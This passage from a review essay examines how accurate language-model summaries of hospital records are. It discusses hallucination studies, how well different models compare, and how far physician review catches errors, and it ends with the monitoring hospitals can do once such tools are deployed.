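Kocaman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have led on conciseness because they were trained to be brief. That training could also have affected the factuality ratings, because a shorter summary contains fewer statements for a reader to doubt. The study is reasonable evidence that physicians can like the summaries of a well-trained 8-billion-parameter model at least as much as GPT-4o's, but weak evidence that the smaller model made fewer factual errors.

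### Hallucination tests without a source note

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general and four medical models for medical hallucination and found that the general models did much better. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model also from Google, scored 87.6%, and over 97% when the prompt told it to reason step by step.

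These tests have little to do with summarising. Some ask a model to assess a suggested answer to an exam question, to identify that none of the options is correct, or to identify a question as nonsense. Others give it the identification number of a medical paper and ask for the title. A model without a search tool has to recall the title, decline to answer, or make one up. When summarising, the model is given the facts and only has to avoid adding others.

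The general models also had advantages besides their broad training. In an early version of the study, two of the medical models had 13 billion parameters and were derived from Meta's Llama, while the general models included the latest reasoning systems from OpenAI and Google. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability, not narrow specialisation, but their comparison can't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of the models' size, age and reasoning ability.

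In a part of the study closer to clinical summarization, the team gave a model 20 published case reports and asked it to put the events in order or explain the laboratory results. The model generally got the order right, but it left out one patient's history of oxycodone and cocaine use, although the case was about opioid addiction. In another case it omitted a very high lactate level, a sign that the tissues were not getting enough oxygen. A test for invented answers would not have found these omissions.

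*MedHallu* (2025) is slightly more relevant because it also tests models when they have supporting text. It tests whether models can detect false answers to 10,000 medical questions. General models could outperform medical ones when both were given relevant background knowledge. Writing a faithful summary also requires checking statements against a text, although detecting a false statement is a different skill from avoiding one.

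### FLAN-T5 scored for hallucination

*AgenticSum* compares a new summarising method with several existing models, including FLAN-T5, on hospital notes and doctor-patient conversations. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters rated each summary for hallucination on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (major fabrications).

| Model | Parameters | Hospital notes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | About 0.7 billion | 2.52 | 2.47 |
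| FLAN-T5 | Not stated | 2.37 | 2.41 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 2.35 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 2.11 | 2.20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 2.19 | 2.23 |
| MedAlpaca | 7 billion | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| AgenticSum, built on Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.88 | 2.08 |

FLAN-T5 did slightly worse than the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, but the differences are small. Its scores for individual hospital notes had a standard deviation of 0.80, about three times the gap between it and Llama 3.2. The FLAN-T5 in the table may not resemble the one at Stanford. Its ROUGE-L on the hospital notes was only 7.8, which suggests it was not fine-tuned for the task.

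The judge may also have missed real differences. The hospital notes averaged 2,267 tokens, more than four times the length on which Google trained FLAN-T5, yet FLAN-T5 scored almost the same for completeness (3.18) as Mistral (3.19). Either FLAN-T5 handled long notes unusually well or the judge failed to detect how much was missing. The biases of LLM judges are another reason not to draw strong conclusions from such small differences.

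The method itself shows that a small model can improve without any further training. It works as a loop around Llama 3.2:

1. Software scores the sentences of the note for importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones.
2. The model drafts a summary from these sentences.
3. For each sentence of the draft, the software measures how much of the model's attention went to the note instead of to the words it had already written. A low share suggests that the model was continuing its own text. A separate prompt asks whether the note explicitly supports the sentence.
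4. The model rewrites the sentences that fail either check.
5. The software repeats the checks and stops when no new problems appear, the attention scores settle or the loop reaches a fixed limit.

Twenty-three people compared drafts with final versions for three notes. On a five-point scale, their average rating of hallucination was around 4 for the drafts and around 2 for the final versions. These ratings are weak evidence of how often the method works, because the team chose drafts that contained hallucinations and only eight of the raters had a medical or doctoral degree.

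Like VeriFact, the loop can't detect omissions, even ones that matter more than the hallucinations it removes. In one published example, the patient had severe depression and, the night before, had thought of suicide and had a plan. The draft invented a history of car accidents and a "Dr. Stern". The corrected version removed both but, like the draft, didn't mention the suicidal thoughts.

### Which differences between the models matter

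A few comparisons help separate the effects of context length, architecture, size and training, but none both changes only one of these factors and measures errors in summaries.

Context length can't explain GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 on the patient instructions, because a hospital course of about 550 words fits easily in either model's context window. Context length would still matter for FLAN-T5 on long notes.

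Whether a model is an encoder-decoder or decoder-only seems to matter little. FLAN-T5, an encoder-decoder, and the decoder-only Gemma 3 had nearly identical hallucination scores in *AgenticSum*. LED, another encoder-decoder, did worse than the decoder-only models on patient instructions, but it had also been trained on far more uncleaned examples. In earlier experiments with matched training, the two designs were about equally good after instruction training.

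Size probably helps, but the evidence is thin. By the judge's scores, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral had slightly more hallucinations than the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025) tested 16 models on 30,000 hospital notes without fine-tuning them. When the models summarised in their own words, GPT-4o and open models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were among the leaders, but models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were often competitive. The study used automatic scores and did not count errors, so the small models could have matched the large ones in wording while making more mistakes.

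**Task tuning**, or fine-tuning on the summarising task itself, can increase or reduce errors, depending on the training examples. The team did not test Llama 2 with a prompt alone, so its results don't show whether fine-tuning made it better or worse.

**Medical tuning** means extra training on medical text or questions, with or without training on the summarising task. The best way to judge it is to compare models of the same size:

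| General model | Medical model | Parameters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | BioMistral | 7 billion | Stroke summaries, both fine-tuned | Hallucinations in 23% and 25% |
| Mistral | MedAlpaca | 7 billion | Hospital notes, scored by a judge | 2.19 and 2.21 (lower is better) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-Med | 7 billion | Questions about medical images | General model better |
| Qwen3-VL | MedGemma | 4 billion | Questions about medical images | General model better |

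The last two rows come from *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), in which the general model did better on every type of image. Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different companies, so medical training alone does not explain the gap between them. The comparison of Mistral and BioMistral is the most useful because both models learned the same task from the same reports. BioMistral started from a slightly older version of Mistral, and its medical training did not detectably reduce hallucinations.

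Another medical model in the Berlin study, OpenBioLLM, scored clearly worse on automatic metrics than all the other models. The Stanford team's earlier work on CT and MRI reports did find that training on hospital notes raised automatic scores, so the type of medical text may matter. None of these comparisons suggests that calling a model medical is a good reason to expect fewer hallucinations from it.

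### Practical grounds for choosing

A hospital also has to consider privacy, cost and the work of preparing and checking a model. These don't all favor the same choice.

A hospital that can't send records to an outside company can still run a fairly large general model on its own computers, so privacy, the usual argument for a small model, doesn't always require one. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion about 35. Naemi and Sahafi ran 11 open models, including two with 70 billion parameters, on a local server with a single 40-gigabyte graphics card. Some commercial services also offer stricter terms. Hegselmann and colleagues used GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service with an exemption from human review of their data.

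Naemi and Sahafi found small models faster and cheaper to run, but the cost of a doctor's time can easily outweigh that advantage. If one in four stroke summaries contains a hallucination and nobody knows which, a radiologist has to check the vessel, the side and the outcome in all of them. Checking an impression of a few lines may take about as long as writing it. The Berlin team also notes that a moderate hallucination rate lengthens the review. They propose showing radiologists only the statements the model is least certain about, but did not test whether the model's certainty would identify the false ones.

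Hospitals already have old notes and summaries to use as training data, but cleaning them takes a long time. Labelling the hallucinations in 100 patient instructions took each of the two medical students 36 hours, including the time spent reaching agreement, and the team still had to correct the text. At the initial pace of 18 minutes each, 1,900 examples like those in the Berlin study would take one person about 570 hours to label. Five examples for a prompt would take an hour and a half. GPT-4 did about as well without examples, so a hospital might not need any.

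Automatic cleaning could reduce the work. Hegselmann and colleagues cite an earlier project in which automatically revising 45,000 training examples lowered the hallucination rate. They had less success using GPT-4 to find hallucinations. With the best prompt, it found about a fifth of those the students had marked in the doctors' instructions, and only a fifth of its flags were right. Newer models may do this much better, but a hospital would have to check that before letting one edit its training data.

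**Fixed versions** are an advantage of open models. A hospital that keeps a copy of the weights can go on using the exact model it tested. The company behind a commercial model can replace or withdraw a version, and an error rate measured on the old version may not apply to the new one. Naemi and Sahafi set the temperature to zero and say this guarantees reproducible output, but that setting doesn't prevent the model itself from changing. However, a fixed model doesn't improve, so a hospital that fine-tuned Llama 2 in 2023 would have to repeat the training and tests to benefit from a better open model.

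**Notes from another hospital** are a particular risk for a fine-tuned model, which has learned one hospital's style and unstated assumptions. The Stanford group's small radiology model did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of scan even from the same hospital. The Berlin study drew its training and test reports from the same department, and its paper notes that the reports may share a similar style. A general model used without local examples isn't tuned to any one hospital's style, though it may misread abbreviations that only one hospital uses.

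Neither the Berlin study nor the patient-instruction study tested its fine-tuned models on another hospital's notes, so the size of the effect on factual errors is unknown. A hospital could measure it by having two clinicians mark the hallucinations and missing facts in two models' summaries of the same 20 local notes. At the students' pace, this would take each clinician 8 to 12 hours. This sample would be large enough to reveal a difference as large as the one between Llama 2 and GPT-4, but not one of a few percentage points.

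## What happens when hospitals use the summaries

Many American hospitals use summaries written by language models. JUCM reported that 31.5% of acute care hospitals in a 2024 survey had generative AI built into their record systems. By January 2026, clinicians were using Epic's patient summaries over 16 million times a month, according to a company spokesperson in a news story that the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026) reposted.

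Researchers choose the notes and grade the model's summaries in a laboratory test, but in a hospital, software chooses the notes and a busy doctor decides what to correct before a draft enters the record. Two doctors may also get different summaries of the same patient. Only a few studies have examined these issues, some in live care and others using real records in a test setting.

### Which notes go into a summary

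Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's inpatient summary tool, IP Insights, in a seven-hospital system and posted a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. That would be about three notes for a stay with 55, the average in the Chicago dataset described earlier.

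Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool overlooks more than 94% of the clinical record is too strong, because doctors copy so much text forward that one recent progress note may repeat most of the previous week. Three well-chosen notes could cover a simple stay, but three notes could also leave out the only one by a specialist who changed the diagnosis. Readers can't tell from the percentage which of these happened.

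The average may also hide a problem with long stays. If a tool uses about five notes per patient, it covers a quarter of a 20-note record but only 2.5% of a 200-note one, so the patients with the most complicated histories would get the least complete summaries. Experiments that leave out long stays or give the model every note can't reveal this.

An older Epic tool had a similar limitation at the University of California, San Diego. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, the study mentioned earlier for the heart-valve error, tested it in 2024 with the original GPT-4. The notes and the summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that this left room for only two notes. Newer models accept far more text, so a small context window is unlikely to explain the 5.8% in the 2026 study unless the tool still used an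 old model. The San Diego paper points out that longer inputs take more time and money to process and can make the model's output worse, which may be why a vendor would limit them.

*MedAgentBrief* describes a Stanford tool of the same name that drafts summaries at midnight from all the signed physician notes from a hospital stay. A draft therefore can't include a test result or a change of plan from the morning the patient goes home, or a fact that appears only in a nurse's note or a laboratory table.

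### Whether a second summary matches the first

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries. The wording was identical in 32.7% of pairs, and the meaning was the same in 37.9%. The meaning therefore changed in about 239 of the 259 pairs whose wording differed.

A pair could be among the 62% that differed without containing a contradiction. The summaries averaged about 60 atomic claims, and under a strict definition one extra or missing claim would make a pair differ. Some changes would have been correct if new notes had entered the record between the two summaries.

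When summaries of the same patient's notes vary, a doctor who reads one in the morning may learn about an allergy that is missing from the version a colleague reads in the afternoon. This variation also makes testing harder, because approving one summary doesn't guarantee that the next will be as good.

### How far to trust the 11.79% figure

Bodanki and colleagues built a detector that split each summary into individual claims and looked for false ones. They developed it on 30 summaries, validated it on another five and then ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

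The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of the 295 claims in the five validation summaries and disagreed on nine. Even a detector that flagged nothing would have agreed on about 88% if 12% of the claims were false.

The agreement figure also combines false alarms with missed errors, so it isn't enough to correct the flagged rate in the usual way. If the detector was wrong on 3.05% of all claims, the true rate would be between 8.7%, if every mistake was a false alarm, and 14.8%, if every mistake was a missed error. Even the lower rate comes to about five false claims per summary.

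That range assumes that the detector performed equally well on the other 671 summaries, and nine disagreements are too few to establish this. If the claims were independent, the true share of disagreements could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.7%. At 5.7%, the hallucination rate could be as low as 6.1% or as high as 17.5%. The real uncertainty is greater because claims from one summary come from the same patient and often from the same notes, and five summaries are too few to show how the detector handles the variety of patients in seven hospitals.

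The validation set probably contained only about 35 false claims. If the physicians saw the detector's verdicts before giving their own, as the word "adjudication" may suggest, they could also have been more likely to agree with them.

Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as fabricated, but a flagged claim may not be an error, and a flag doesn't show how serious an error is. The rate depends on whether the detector counted reasonable inferences as supported, and on which text it searched. If the detector searched only the notes, but the summary tool also used medication lists or test results, the detector would have flagged some true claims. The study is good evidence that the summaries contained many questionable statements, but much weaker evidence of how many could mislead a doctor.

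### What physicians notice

In the San Diego study, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried the chart-review tool on recent patient records. They were testing it before its launch, not treating patients with it. They gave feedback on 208 summaries, with written comments on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments into categories:

| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Positive (accurate or relevant) | 71 |
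| Missing information | 46 |
| Token limits and other technical problems | 27 |
| Formatting suggestions | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Hallucination or erroneous information | 5 |
| Slow, repetitive or biased | 6 |

Physicians reported missing information nine times as often as hallucinations. Some of it was missing because the tool hadn't included the right note, but one summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, even though this was in one of the notes it covered. The tool also used the same prompt for every department, although emergency and primary care physicians need different details.

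The most serious example concerns aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The San Diego paper describes the error inconsistently. According to its discussion section, the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but according to the physician's comment, the stenosis was "severe" in the cardiology note and "moderate" in the summary. The comment is probably right, since the physician compared the texts. The error it describes is also the more worrying one, because severe stenosis may require a new valve, and a doctor who read only the summary could miss the urgency.

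The counts don't give an error rate because nobody asked the physicians to check every statement. A physician could comment on a summary's length without noticing that a date was wrong. Physicians also had to rate each summary as positive or negative, and some gave a positive rating but described problems in their comments, which a hospital would have missed if it counted only the ratings.

In a Stanford pilot in live care, MedAgentBrief used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital courses for 11 hospitalists over ten weeks in 2025. According to epocrates, the tool refined each draft, then checked it for hallucinations, and linked each statement to its source note. The physicians received the drafts by email and could use, edit or ignore them. They used the drafts for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

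They returned feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They also judged how much harm each draft could have caused if nobody had edited it:

| Possible harm from the unedited draft | Drafts (of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild, likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate, likely | 1 |
| Severe | 0 |

At least 25 drafts contained a reported error, but only 12 had any potential for harm, so the physicians considered at least 13 flawed drafts harmless. A count of false claims can't show how many flawed drafts are harmless.

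But the physicians could assess only the errors they noticed, and they chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used and 7% of those they didn't. If they ignored some drafts because of poor quality, the 88% figure makes the tool look safer than it was. The patients on this unit were also less seriously ill than many hospital patients, which *MedAgentBrief* lists as a limitation.

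The effect on workload was mixed. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.03), but a separate measure of mental workload didn't change significantly. Only ten physicians completed both surveys and there was no comparison group, so the drop could have had other causes. Of seven physicians with earlier timing data, five spent less time on each summary, by up to 2.9 minutes, and two spent more, by up to 1.5 minutes. Two-thirds of the physicians felt the tool saved them time. Stanford University (2026) describes the time saved as modest compared with the effort physicians felt they had been spared.

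### Less editing but more errors

Hospitals often treat a doctor's signature on a draft as the final safety check. Small and colleagues tested how well doctors can improve a draft under time pressure. They selected 100 general-medicine stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone from December 2023. Each stay had two hospital courses, the physicians' original and one from Epic's GPT-based tool described earlier.

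Ten residents did this exercise on past cases. They spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each hospital course, without knowing who or what had written it.

| Average | Model's version | Physicians' version |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added, removed or replaced | 617 | 782 |
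| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The share of text edited is the number of character changes divided by the length of the original or edited text, whichever is longer. The model's versions were longer, so the same number of changes produced a smaller percentage. The difference in the number of changes was not statistically significant, so the claim that the model's drafts needed less editing depends partly on how the team measured editing.

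The measure of change in meaning compares vectors for the two texts, so, like BERTScore, it may be almost unaffected by a correction from "left" to "right". A small measured change therefore doesn't show that the original had few factual errors.

Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing their origin. They found the model's versions more complete. For avoiding false information, they preferred the physicians' version in 52 of 200 ratings and the model's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physicians' version only slightly better. The attending physicians attributed many of the model's errors to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order, the known weakness of the tool's summaries of summaries.

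These errors remained after a resident edited the text. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, links the result to automation bias, the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. Small and colleagues call the result the first evidence that such drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors.

The result is consistent with automation bias but doesn't prove it, because the team didn't count errors before the residents edited the drafts. If the model's drafts had twice as many errors and the residents caught half of the errors in both versions, the model's drafts would still have twice as many after editing. The residents also hadn't treated these patients. A doctor who had might notice more mistakes, although a doctor finishing several discharges might spend less than 13 minutes on each.

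### Which errors doctors correct

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that compared drafts with final documents. The trial randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open model on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts.

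| Error in the AI draft | Before review | Corrected | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The counts are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The true share that doctors corrected could plausibly lie between 61% and 93% for unsupported additions, and between 13% and 48% for wrong expansions.

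In this report, a wrongly expanded abbreviation counts as an inaccuracy. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate. A doctor who wrote "MS" may read the wrong term in the summary as the one they meant. An invented appointment is probably easier to notice, because the doctor won't remember arranging it. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone can't confirm it.

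Wrongly expanded abbreviations made up half of these 44 errors in the drafts but 80% of the 20 that remained after review. A doctor who later reads the signed summaries and finds few invented facts could therefore become too confident in the rest of the text. The wrong expansion also replaces the original abbreviation, so the doctor can't tell from the summary that it was ambiguous.

The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they hadn't simply signed them unread. But the number of edits is a poor measure of safety, because a doctor can improve a draft's style and still leave a wrong diagnosis in it.

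None of the final records for physicians contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. That is encouraging, but the trial included only 58 AI-drafted documents, so the true rate could still be about 5%. Families in both groups understood their instructions about equally well. The trial took place in one department and didn't follow the children's long-term health.

Doctors can also make a draft less complete by editing it. In a South Korean study, six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes by hand and another 300 with an AI draft, all from the same 50 cases. JUCM reports that the AI-assisted notes scored higher than the manual ones for completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20). But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, so the physicians' edits removed about a third of the drafts' advantage over manual notes. Some of the cuts may have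 made the notes easier to read, but the ratings suggest that physicians also removed useful information.

### Why physicians and software report different rates

An automated checker at Stanford found far more hallucinations than physicians reported in the MedAgentBrief pilot. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. Clinicians used it in 23,000 sessions in its first three months, most commonly for summarising. The team estimated errors with the checker, which they adapted from VeriFact.

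| Tool | Who or what looked for errors | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Epic chart review, San Diego | Physicians writing comments | 5 reports in 147 sets of comments, including other errors |
| MedAgentBrief, Stanford | Physicians returning a form | 2 in 100 summaries |
| ChatEHR, Stanford | Software | 0.73 per summary |
| Epic IP Insights, seven hospitals | Software | 11.79% of claims, or about 7 per summary |

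If ChatEHR's hallucinations occurred at random, with an average of 0.73 per summary, about 52% of summaries would contain at least one. Physicians in the MedAgentBrief pilot reported hallucinations in 2% of summaries. The tools, instructions and source notes differed, so the gap doesn't measure how many hallucinations physicians missed. The detection methods may also contribute to the gap, because physicians report only what they notice and software raises false alarms.

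The checker also flagged an average of 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary. Shah and colleagues define an inaccuracy as a statement that contradicts the source, and a hallucination as one that the retrieved text doesn't support. A failed search should therefore inflate the hallucination count more than the inaccuracy count. Neither figure is a confirmed error rate, because the checker probably shares VeriFact's other weaknesses.

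Automated counts can find possible errors that nobody reported, but physicians' reports are better evidence of which visible errors affect care. Neither can replace a sample in which trained reviewers check both the draft and the final text against the record. The children's emergency trial comes closest to this, so its results are more informative about human review than those of the seven-hospital study, which covers many more claims.

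Both kinds of evidence also depend on who reads the summary. A doctor who treated the patient can notice that a discharge draft leaves out an operation, but one who opens a chart summary before meeting the patient has no memory of their care to check it against, and may be using the summary to avoid reading the notes. The San Diego paper recommends treating chart summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reviewing the chart.

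How much protection a doctor's review provides therefore depends on whether the doctor knows the patient. A treating doctor will probably remove many invented events, but current evidence doesn't show that they will reliably catch a wrongly expanded abbreviation or a small change in severity. A doctor new to the patient is less likely to catch even a major omission. In the seven-hospital survey, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification. Yesil Science interprets this as a lack of trust, but given the number of flagged claims, it could equally mean that many clinicians trust the tool too much.

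Links to the source notes may help physicians check summaries. After the NYU study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to each fact to make checking faster. Citations don't help physicians find facts that the summary leaves out, and they help only if physicians open them. MedAgentBrief had such links, but its pilot had no comparison group without them, so their effect is unknown.

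### What a hospital should monitor

Shah and colleagues monitor whether the system runs properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it helps. They test tools that perform a fixed task on a set of past records with answers that clinicians have checked, and repeat the test whenever a company updates or withdraws the model. They also extract some of the records again from time to time, because a change in the hospital's software can cut off a source of data even when the model hasn't changed.

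A hospital should also record which notes the tool used and which it left out. It should calculate the percentage used separately for long stays and for important kinds of notes, such as specialist consultations and operation reports, not just an overall average. To measure stability, the hospital can generate two summaries from the same notes and count the differences that would affect care.

The most useful check compares the draft, the signed version and the record. Reviewers mark the errors in the draft and see which of them remain after the doctor's edits:

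share caught = errors corrected by the doctor / errors in the draft

Reviewers should calculate this separately for hallucinations, inaccuracies and omissions. In the children's emergency trial, the combined figure was 24 of 44 (55%), which did not show the poor result for abbreviations. Reviewers should also look for errors the doctor introduced and useful facts the doctor deleted.

Measuring the share of errors caught to within ten percentage points requires a sample of about 100 errors. At the trial's rate of 0.76 errors per draft, reviewers would need about 130 drafts, or more to estimate the share separately for each type of error. A large hospital could do that, but a small one might have to combine its results with those of other hospitals using the same tool.

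Automated checks can cover more summaries between these audits. Stanford runs its ChatEHR checker on a 10% sample of sessions. As long as the checker stays the same, the results can reveal a sudden change after a software update, even if the error rate is uncertain. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes looking for omissions with a panel of language models that scores whether the summary includes important facts. Clinicians would still need to check that the panel agrees with them on local records.

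Clinicians' comments are also worth collecting, particularly those on drafts they decided not to use. In *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, Liang, Colston and colleagues used a language model to sort such comments into themes. The method sometimes created duplicate categories, but it can help a hospital find recurring complaints among comments that nobody has time to read. A fall in complaints may only mean that doctors have stopped reporting problems or checking the drafts.

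Hospitals should measure time savings with the record system's logs as well as surveys, since the physicians in the MedAgentBrief pilot felt a larger benefit than the logs showed. They also need to track what happens to patients after discharge. An incident report about a missed appointment or a wrong medicine should include the summary the next doctor read and the AI draft it was based on, so investigators can see where the mistake began.
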